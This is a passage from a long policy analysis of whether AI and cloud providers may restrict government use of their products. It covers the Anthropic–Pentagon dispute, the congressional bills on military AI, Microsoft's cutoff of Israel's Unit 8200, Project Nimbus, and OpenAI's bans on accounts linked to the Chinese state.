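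A licence gives a supplier less than a legal veto over the US government, as a dispute over one of these caps shows. The Navy installed a German company's 3D-graphics program, Bitmanagement's BS Contact Geo, on more than 400,000 computers without properly running the tool that was supposed to limit simultaneous use. In 2021 a federal appeals court held the government liable for copyright infringement, and the company was later awarded $154,400. Under federal law, a copyright owner in this position can claim money but cannot get an order to stop the government's use. The same is generally true of a supplier suing for breach of contract. If the Pentagon had used its copy of Claude Gov for something Anthropic prohibited, Anthropic could probably have sought damages and stopped supplying new models, but a court would have been unlikely to order the Pentagon to stop using the model it already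 had.

The closest precedent for Anthropic's limits is Pfizer's 2016 decision to restrict the sale of seven drugs so that US states could not use them in executions. Pfizer required government buyers to certify that they would use the drugs only for patient care. More than twenty other manufacturers already had similar policies. Executions were lawful in those states, juries had imposed the sentences, and Pfizer objected on moral grounds. Critics made much the same complaint that they now make about Anthropic. In 2015 Justice Samuel Alito had spoken of a "guerrilla war against the death penalty".

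Some states instead bought execution drugs from pharmacies that mix them to order, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. But Ohio's governor has repeatedly postponed executions because of the manufacturers' objections. The example supports both sides of the argument. Companies have long refused to let states use their products for lawful killing, usually without preventing the state from acting, but a refusal by a whole industry can come close to changing public policy.

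### Executives without a mandate

Amodei answers to no voter, but few people think that a doctor needs a mandate to refuse to take part in an execution, or that an engineer needs one to turn down a job at a weapons factory. Elections confer authority to use public power, while a person who refuses to help is only exercising control over their own work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* also argues that a company that rejects domestic surveillance is not inventing a principle, because the Constitution and statutes already restrict how the government monitors Americans. That helps to defend the content of Anthropic's limit, though Anthropic wanted the limit because those rules left gaps.

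A developer may also know things that officials do not, as Amodei argued in his emails to Michael. If Claude confuses civilians with soldiers under certain conditions, its developer may well be the first to find out.

American law already has a rule for this kind of knowledge. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who died when he could not get out of his aircraft after it crashed into the sea. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Once the contractor has given its warning, the government decides whether to take the risk.

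The argument from expertise supports a strong duty to disclose and a right to withhold any guarantee. It gives weaker support to a ban that the customer cannot lift after being warned. It is weaker still for surveillance, where the main danger is that Claude would do the job well. An AI company can explain better than most what a model makes possible, but whether a country should permit it is a political question.

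### Few suppliers and growing dependence

The reply that the state can buy elsewhere works only if another supplier offers what it needs. Until February 2026, Anthropic was the only company with a leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A handful of American firms can build models of that quality, and if all of them banned the same use, the state would be in Ohio's position. Wildeford warns of a "patchwork of private restrictions" if every contractor could carve out exceptions on moral grounds. The combined restrictions on any one system could be stricter than any supplier intended, because a tool built from five companies' products would have to satisfy five sets of terms.

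The problem gets worse as dependence grows. Staff learn to work with a model, contractors build software around it, and older methods disappear. Removing Claude took the Pentagon until about October. During those months, a supplier with the technical means to cut off access would have had much more power than when it signed the contract. The Pentagon can limit this risk by keeping several suppliers ready, and has since tried to, but that costs money and means settling for whichever models are available.

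The most troubling rejoinder is that Anthropic used its freedom to prohibit mass surveillance, but another developer could use the same freedom to stop regulators from investigating its business, refuse service to officials from one political party, or forbid the military from defending an ally whose enemy buys the developer's chips or cars. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to set terms has to explain what is wrong with these restrictions. The D.C. Circuit's majority avoided the question by holding that the statute at issue concerns "what Anthropic does, not why", in a passage quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

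A general ban that a company publishes before the sale and applies to every government, whatever its party, is much harder to abuse than a power to decide case by case. Buyers can plan around it, and outsiders can criticise it. But a company can still write a bad rule in general terms, so the purpose of a limit matters too. A ban on mass surveillance keeps everyone, including the company that imposes it, from having a certain power, whereas a ban on antitrust investigations increases the company's own power.

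This distinction also weakens Thompson's argument. Even if he is right that advanced AI will be as important as nuclear weapons, removing two lines from a contract would give the executive branch more power without reducing Anthropic's, since the company would still own its models and could use them as it liked. Thompson prefers an elected government to an unelected chief executive, and he wants Congress to respond to AI surveillance with new laws and stronger oversight. Until Congress does so, his preference leaves the decision with the agencies that would carry out the surveillance.

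Wiblin raises two further objections to Thompson. The first is that expecting a powerful state to crush a rival does not make it right for the state to do so. The second is that a government that truly feared private AI power would have regulated the whole industry, but the administration punished a single company and signed contracts with its competitors. The second objection is about the administration's motives, so it does not address Thompson's concern about future companies.

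### A forbidden strike

Suppose Congress has authorised a war, military lawyers have approved an attack on an ammunition depot, and officers want a model to help plan it. The developer's policy forbids this use because its leaders oppose the war. All three objections are strong here because the public knows about the war and can vote on it, the officers may have no time to find another tool, and the company is substituting its own foreign policy for that of an elected government.

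The company could still have declined to sell to the military. But selling a general planning tool gives it no special knowledge of whether this depot is a proper target. Anthropic's two limits did not give it a veto over targets like this one. Its limit on weapons would matter only if the officers wanted Claude to choose and attack targets without a human decision. In that case, the developer's knowledge of how the model fails would be relevant.

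### Profiling the government's critics

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to profile everyone who has publicly criticised the war. It has bought their location data. Its lawyers have found an exception to the rule against keeping records of political activity, and have classified the opinion that explains it.

In this case, the constitutional objection almost becomes an argument for refusing. Voters do not know about the programme, some of them are its targets, and the officials who approved it benefit if the targets keep quiet. The practical objection has little force, because nobody in combat depends on the model's answer and a refusal would cause at worst a delay. Refusing also gives the developer no access to the profiles and no control over the critics.

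Luckey's problem of definitions remains, because the agency may describe its targets as violent extremists, and a few of them may be. A ban on investigating anyone with political opinions would also protect people planning attacks. A developer can reduce the problem by basing its limit on individual suspicion, so that the agency may investigate a critic when it has evidence of a crime but may not start from a list of critics. Borderline cases would still arise. If the developer wrongly refused a use, the agency would lose a convenient tool, but if it wrongly allowed one, the agency could keep secret files on thousands of people.

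### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the standard example of a supplier that interfered in a war, though people often get the facts wrong. Ukraine's army came to depend on it for communications soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection near the coast.

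Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of Crimea. After Musk disputed this, Isaacson corrected his account to say that coverage near Crimea had never been on, that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought it was, and that Musk had refused an urgent request to activate it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He later added that US sanctions prevented him from activating service in Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential directive to activate it.

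A second episode, if it happened, fits the usual story better. Citing three people familiar with the order, Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of coverage in late September 2022 in areas that included parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was retaking territory. Reuters said that at least a hundred terminals went offline, that troops lost contact with drones, and that a Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. It is well established that Musk declined to extend a service during a war, but the claim that he withdrew one rests on anonymous sources and remains disputed.

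Either episode is good evidence for the practical objection. Ukraine had no comparable alternative, and one man made a decision with military consequences at short notice, without a rule that Ukrainian planners could have read in advance. The constitutional objection is harder to apply, because Ukraine's leaders answer to Ukrainian voters and SpaceX is subject to American law. If the US government had wanted the Sevastopol attack to succeed, it could have approved the coverage and told Musk to provide it. Musk refused partly by his own choice and partly because the US government had not made a decision.

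The case also shows that a supplier's power to cut off service depends on the technology. Every message a soldier sends relies on satellites that SpaceX keeps running, so the company can cut off a region in moments. Anthropic could not do this to Claude Gov because it had no access to the networks Claude Gov ran on. Michael's original fear therefore fit a supplier like SpaceX much better than it fit Anthropic, the company he was trying to exclude.

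The US government also responded differently to Starlink. SpaceX had actually refused a wartime request, and the government dealt with this by buying more control from the company. In June 2023, the Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine. SpaceX also created a military service, Starshield, which according to Isaacson leaves the government to decide how it is used.

### Which objections survive

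The practical objection holds up best. It does not depend on anyone's motives, and the existence of other suppliers does not help a unit that has already built its plans around one of them. But the objection justifies guarantees of supply more than it justifies "any lawful use". A contract can require long notice before a supplier withdraws, let the state keep running the copies it has, and list every prohibited use before the sale. Anthropic's arrangement already had much of this. No contract can guarantee that the next model will comply with the same requests as the last one, so the Pentagon still has reason to test new models and keep a second supplier.

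The constitutional objection holds against a company that judges individual operations, as in the forbidden strike, even if the company's motives are good. The objection fails against a general limit announced in advance, as long as the state can buy elsewhere, and it fails most clearly when officials want to use a model secretly on their own voters. The ban on mass domestic surveillance is therefore the easier of Anthropic's two limits to defend on democratic grounds. The case for the ban on autonomous weapons depends more on the company's knowledge of its product, and it loses that support as the models become more reliable.

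The objection to private power gets stronger as the number of capable suppliers falls, and it becomes harder to reply that a company refusing the state is not commanding it. The objection is a good reason for legislators to take these decisions away from companies. It is a much weaker reason to hand them to a defence secretary, who would then hold the power that Thompson does not want Amodei to have, with fewer people able to refuse him.

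## Limits set by legislatures

People on both sides of the Anthropic dispute look to Congress to settle it. Thompson, one of the company's critics, wants new laws on AI surveillance, and Anthropic defended its own limit by arguing that existing law had fallen behind.

If Congress banned a use, even an "any lawful use" contract would no longer permit it. The ban would also apply to software the Pentagon wrote itself, and no supplier would lose business by insisting on the limit. But by mid-November 2026, none of the limits that members of Congress had proposed that year had become law.

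### The Senate's bills on military AI

Senate Democrats began drafting bills soon after the talks broke down. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on 11 March that Adam Schiff was writing one. Elissa Slotkin introduced another, the AI Guardrails Act, on 17 March. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, spy on Americans, or kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The defence secretary could waive the weapons ban, but only personally and in writing, as Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* explains. He would have to give notice within five days but could put details in a classified annex, so the public might learn of a waiver but not what it allowed.

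Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June is broader. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the senator's office, lists bans on using AI to target or launch nuclear weapons, on mass domestic surveillance, and on developing offensive fully autonomous weapons. For other "high-consequence decisions", the Pentagon would have to designate a person with documented authority and the practical ability to override the system (Small Wars Journal, *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop*, 2026), so investigators would at least know whom to question after a breach.

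The text that got furthest came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, used much of it in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that authorises the Pentagon's programmes. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that such limits would not have been in the base text if they were controversial. The committee may have accepted the limits partly because they forbid so little. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

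Coons and Reed's U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI without a warrant to monitor, track, profile or target anyone reasonably believed to be in the United States. This would protect the foreign students whom OpenAI's contract leaves out. The ban also refers to data of any origin, which should include data from brokers. But its exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law" could weaken these protections.

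This exception could be read narrowly, to cover only surveillance that a statute specifically authorises, or broadly, to cover anything that no law forbids. Under the broad reading, an agency that wanted to profile five million residents from purchased data could still rely on its own lawyers' opinion that a purchase is not a search. A court might well prefer the narrow reading, but few people in the database could get a court to hear their case. If the committee kept this exception, the most advanced proposal in Congress comes close to allowing "any lawful use" on the issue where Anthropic thought the law was too weak.

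The limit on weapons has a similar weakness. Coons and Reed would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase used in Directive 3000.09. They define two levels by how dangerous the weapon would be if it failed, but don't specify what a person has to do. The committee usefully added that operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets, which could help investigators after a wrongful strike.

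The Coons–Reed bill also exempts several kinds of weapons from its review process. The secretary could exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would have to notify Congress's defence committees, and the exemption would fail if any of them objected within 30 days. This committee veto may be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overturn this kind of executive decision only by passing a law, so government lawyers could advise the secretary to ignore a committee's objection.

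The ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is much clearer. Only another statute could create an exception. The ban is also the easiest limit for the Pentagon to accept, because keeping a human in that decision was already US policy.

Congress would learn of breaches mainly from the Pentagon. Under the Coons–Reed bill, the secretary would report to the defence committees every year until 2037, and the department's own privacy director would assess AI systems that use protected personal data. The committee's version adds a repository of failures and near misses. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as intended, although the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. These arrangements would not easily expose a secret programme that was working as its managers wanted.

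The Coons–Reed limits also apply only to the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They would not cover the FBI, the Secret Service or ICE, the three agencies for which Anthropic had limited the use of Claude in 2025. The police and immigration agencies that deal most directly with the public would therefore face none of these limits.

### A stalled bill and a changing directive

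The House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on its version, short of the 60 votes required. Democrats, who had written the limits on AI in the Senate bill, voted against proceeding because of Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget.

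As of 17 November, the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats are set to control both by wide margins from January 2027, which should improve the prospects for stricter limits. But any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Trump could also veto a bill that restricts his administration. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him, as it did with the defence bill on 1 January 2021.

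Trump did not need legislation to update Directive 3000.09, which he had done by mid-June 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that the change would increase the risk to civilians. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Trump's memorandum called for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would provide it. A statute would make such changes harder, but the Coons–Reed bill would still let the Pentagon set part of the standard. The bill requires legal reviews under named department directives "or successor" directives, so officials could alter the reviews by replacing the directives.

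Section 1061 of the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. Each notice must describe the weapon and give the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare says the section gives Congress some view of the department's legal analysis. But a looser directive would require fewer waivers, so Congress would receive fewer notices.

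Suppliers have gained no new protection against retaliation. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that a House committee rejected an amendment responding to the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic. Congress could still narrow the D.C. Circuit's ruling by amending FASCSA to require malicious intent. Until it does, a company that supports a statutory limit but refuses to drop its own usage restrictions still risks exclusion.

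### Personal data that agencies buy

A ban on buying data would do more to prevent mass profiling than the clause in the defence bill, which has many exceptions. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. According to Modern Action's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, the bill would also renew Section 702, the surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad, with more warrants, audits, court review and public reporting. These checks are stronger than an annual report because some of the people who carry them out work outside the agency. But the heading of the purchase ban mentions only law enforcement, so its effect on the Pentagon would depend on whether the ban also covers intelligence agencies.

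The idea has had support in both parties for years. The House voted without opposition in 2023 to add a ban to that year's defence bill, and later passed a separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, according to a letter from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. Neither became law, and agencies kept buying data. According to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2026), the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had recently confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data.

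A related proposal would have required officials to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. It failed in the House in 2024 in a 212–212 tie, according to the watchdog group POGO. In April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal of the programme with criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement. The Senate would not take it up, and Congress passed a 45-day extension instead, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In early June seven Republican senators joined nearly every Democrat to defeat another extension, according to Common Dreams.

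Reformers had hoped that Section 702's expiry date would force a compromise, because supporters of the programme needed a new law. But collection continued after the section lapsed, so the date gave reformers less leverage than it had seemed to.

### Exemptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts police more than any of these bills would. It bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, and it bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They generally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, and they must notify regulators of each use.

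Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, so it can also cover private contractors. If a developer sells the same model to an army and a police force, the Act applies to the model and to the police's use of it, but not to the army's use.

The exemption puts much of the kind of surveillance at issue in the United States outside the Act. The Act bars police from ranking residents by their likelihood of committing crimes using only their profiles, but an intelligence service could do so in the name of national security. The service would still have to respect human rights law and national surveillance statutes, though the government makes the first decision about whether the activity counts as national security.

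The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities are supposed to respect international law and democratic institutions. This condition addresses the danger of governments spying on political opponents, but a government that abuses its intelligence services is unlikely to admit breaking it.

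### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In November 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked a review conference in Geneva to start negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

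The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate, which gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations at the UN General Assembly's First Committee a month earlier. The Red Cross has the better case on speed because opponents keep their veto. The experts must also work by consensus, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) notes.

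Even a binding protocol might not protect people from their own government. The convention covers armed conflict and, since a 2001 amendment, civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the negotiators gave the protocol a wider scope, a government could sign it and still use autonomous weapons against protesters.

### When the legislature supports the abuse

Legislators are elected, so the limits they set avoid the complaint that nobody elected Amodei. Legislatures are slow partly because they debate, but delay is still a drawback when developers release new models every few months. Members of both parties proposed a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches in 2023, and it took three years to reach a committee's draft of the defence bill, even though it was the least controversial of the limits.

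A legislature can also authorise the uses that a limit is meant to prevent. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, where Viktor Orbán's party held a two-thirds majority, passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The Budapest march went ahead that June with a very large crowd. As far as Hungarian law was concerned, an "any lawful use" contract would have let the authorities use a supplier's software to identify the marchers. Legal scholars argued that the law violated the EU's AI Act, which shows the value of rules that a national majority cannot repeal. But the Act's protection would not apply if the government could credibly present the march as a matter of national security.

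A supplier's own ban would remain in its contract after such a vote and could give its staff grounds to refuse. The ban would be much less secure if the same majority then passed a law requiring the supplier to help.

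## Providers that cut off state customers over surveillance

A usage restriction has little force if the supplier keeps serving a customer that breaks it. The supplier's strongest response is to cut off service. This is harsher than declining a contract, as Google did when it left the Pentagon's drone competition, because a customer that already depends on a service may have to replace it quickly. A cutoff also goes further than a model's refusal, which blocks one request but leaves the account open. Providers can also cut off access to products such as data storage, which aren't trained to refuse requests.

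The best-documented case is Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to disable services used by Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit.

### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the British newspaper The Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The three outlets had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

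The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure where the unit could keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, whether or not it suspected them. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

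By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. If the Dutch data were all phone calls, it would amount to nearly 40 hours for every Palestinian in the two territories, but the true figure is probably lower because dozens of other army units also used Azure and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr, gives a later estimate of up to 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls.

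Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. But one officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and didn't have a good enough reason, it searched the person's stored calls for an excuse. An archive of everyone's calls makes this possible because almost anyone will have said something incriminating over several years.

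Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to believe because Microsoft had already acknowledged selling cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry.

### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft had investigated its Israeli military business once before. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli army used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. According to SecurityWeek, the AP had also seen internal data linking several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. Microsoft (2025) said on 15 May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that the army had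 used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms.

Microsoft said it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. This limited visibility does not fully explain the failure, because the archive was on Microsoft's own cloud and the AP had already named the unit.

According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, some Microsoft engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, and staff in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, seem to have understood what it was for. None of this came out in the first review. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them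 it was running out of space for audio files. If these accounts are right, people inside the company knew enough to raise the alarm, but the information did not reach the executives who could act on it.

### Acting without listening to the calls

On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages without opening the ministry's files, as Microsoft's president explained to employees in a memo on 25 September (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

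Because cloud companies charge by use, these records can show which customer is paying, how much storage it fills, in which country, and which AI services it runs. Microsoft found evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, which supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. The records alone would have proved little, since an army could also fill thousands of terabytes with drone footage. The journalists learned what the files contained from their sources.

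Microsoft then gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. This let Microsoft act on strong circumstantial evidence without having to prove what was in the recordings. It never publicly said outright that Unit 8200 had broken its rules. It privately told Israeli officials that the unit had violated its terms of service, according to a Guardian report relayed by Fabian in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

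Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments matter because a cloud company that read a customer's files after every accusation would be useless to hospitals and law firms, and dangerous to journalists and opposition parties. But Microsoft could have examined its own billing records more closely in May without breaking those commitments. IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, similarly complains in a shareholder proposal that the misuse was identified by journalists rather than through Microsoft's own human rights checks.

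### What Microsoft disabled and where the data went

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept providing cybersecurity. Microsoft said in its final summary, published in June 2026, that it still supplied the ministry with software, Azure storage and computing, and AI services such as translation.

The ministry also kept its Office and Windows licences. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide* relays a Middle East Eye report of a software licence contract signed in 2024 and running until 2027. In October 2025 Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding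 Israeli military use of Azure cloud* criticises Microsoft for not saying which services it had disabled and which remained active. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether another unit could do similar work with the remaining services.

The cutoff probably came too late to stop the unit from keeping its recordings. Reporter.gr reports that Israel moved the data out of the European Union immediately after the August articles, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Access Now's letter cites an allegation that Microsoft helped with the transfer. Sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it arrived there.

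An Israeli security official told the AP that the cutoff had not harmed the army's operational capabilities. He had an obvious reason to play down any damage, but the claim is plausible if the unit already had its data elsewhere.

Microsoft lost business as a result. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites the Israeli newspaper Globes, which reported that defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google and that the ministry wanted a smaller contract with Microsoft. The head of Microsoft Israel also left in May 2026, after the parent company investigated whether his subsidiary had been open about how the ministry used its systems.

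In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or conflict changes. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel, so the company could learn of a case like Unit 8200 before a newspaper reports it. Microsoft is also reviewing how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States. This may matter because an employee with a clearance from the customer's government may be forbidden to tell headquarters what the customer is doing. These measures don't let Microsoft see what a customer stores.

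### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google provide cloud services to Israel's government and army under Project Nimbus, a contract signed in 2021. The New Arab's *Israel uploaded 3.5m images of Palestinians to Amazon facial recognition system* cites a Guardian report that the contract forbids either company to restrict this access on its own initiative, even if users violate the company's terms of service. If so, neither company could lawfully restrict access as Microsoft did.

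The contract is not public, but Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry, described a similar rule in 2021. He said the terms of the tender did not allow the companies to shut down services under pressure from a boycott, and that the companies could not deny service to particular government bodies. The Guardian has also reported that Microsoft's bid for Nimbus suffered because Microsoft would not accept some of Israel's demands.

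Google has repeatedly answered criticism of Nimbus by saying that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, and that the work is not aimed at classified or military tasks related to weapons or intelligence. The Intercept has reported that Israel's tender documents call for terms adapted to the contract, so Google's ordinary policy may not apply in full. Even if it does, that would not contradict The Guardian's report, because a contract can prohibit a use while denying the supplier its most effective remedy, leaving it to complain or sue.

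On 16 November 2026, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. The department wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, which can compare faces. Hindustan Times' *Israeli army uploaded over 3 million photos to Amazon's cloud platform* says the army was using face recognition early in the war to look for hostages and suspected militants. The leaked documents do not establish that Rekognition led to any particular arrest, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon*, and it is unclear whether the project went beyond experiments.

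AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud and that it respects their privacy. Microsoft gave a similar explanation, but Amazon's is less convincing because, according to The New Arab, the department had told the company that it intended to use Rekognition on the photographs, so Amazon did not need to open the files to learn of the plan. But with no right to suspend the service, Amazon would have had little reason to investigate.

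### Face recognition for US police

Amazon had been stricter with American police. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face recognition, and later extended the moratorium indefinitely. The same week, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until Congress passed a national law grounded in human rights.

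Amazon's moratorium cut off at least one existing customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which had been using Rekognition to search its booking photos. Microsoft said it had no US police customers for the technology, so its pledge affected only future sales. Neither company accused a police force of breaking its terms. Because they excluded a whole category of customer, they did not have to monitor anyone or decide whether a particular search was abusive.

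A blanket halt also blocks legitimate work, and Amazon made an exception for finding missing people. Its moratorium covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition to sort images and video, which the moratorium apparently allows.

The halts took two of the largest technology companies out of a market that Congress had not regulated, but police could still buy face recognition from specialist companies such as Clearview AI.

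### OpenAI's bans on accounts linked to the Chinese state

OpenAI has been able to act without help from journalists because it can examine how people use ChatGPT on its own servers. In February 2025 it reported banning a group of accounts whose users had debugged code and written sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was supposed to monitor Western social media for discussion of protests about human rights in China and send reports to the Chinese authorities. It appeared to run on other companies' models, so the ban removed some programming help but could not shut it down.

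In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned other accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, by comparing travel bookings with police records. The ban stopped the user from drafting the plan with ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had built the system.

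OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and that the model had refused. The user later returned for help editing reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI then banned the account. Because the account had stayed open after the refusal, OpenAI learned what the user did next, which it might have missed if it had banned the user immediately.

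OpenAI gave up almost nothing by imposing these bans, because it does not offer ChatGPT in China and the users had no negotiated contract entitling them to continued service. OpenAI also inferred the accounts' links to the Chinese state, and outsiders cannot check those inferences without the underlying data.

### What a cutoff depends on

A provider first has to find out about the forbidden use. OpenAI could read the prompts, whereas Microsoft relied on leaks to explain its billing records. Leaks to the press can therefore reveal what a provider cannot see, but they are unreliable because they require a source willing to take a risk and a journalist able to verify the story. On a classified network, where the developer cannot see the prompts, a source who disclosed them could go to prison.

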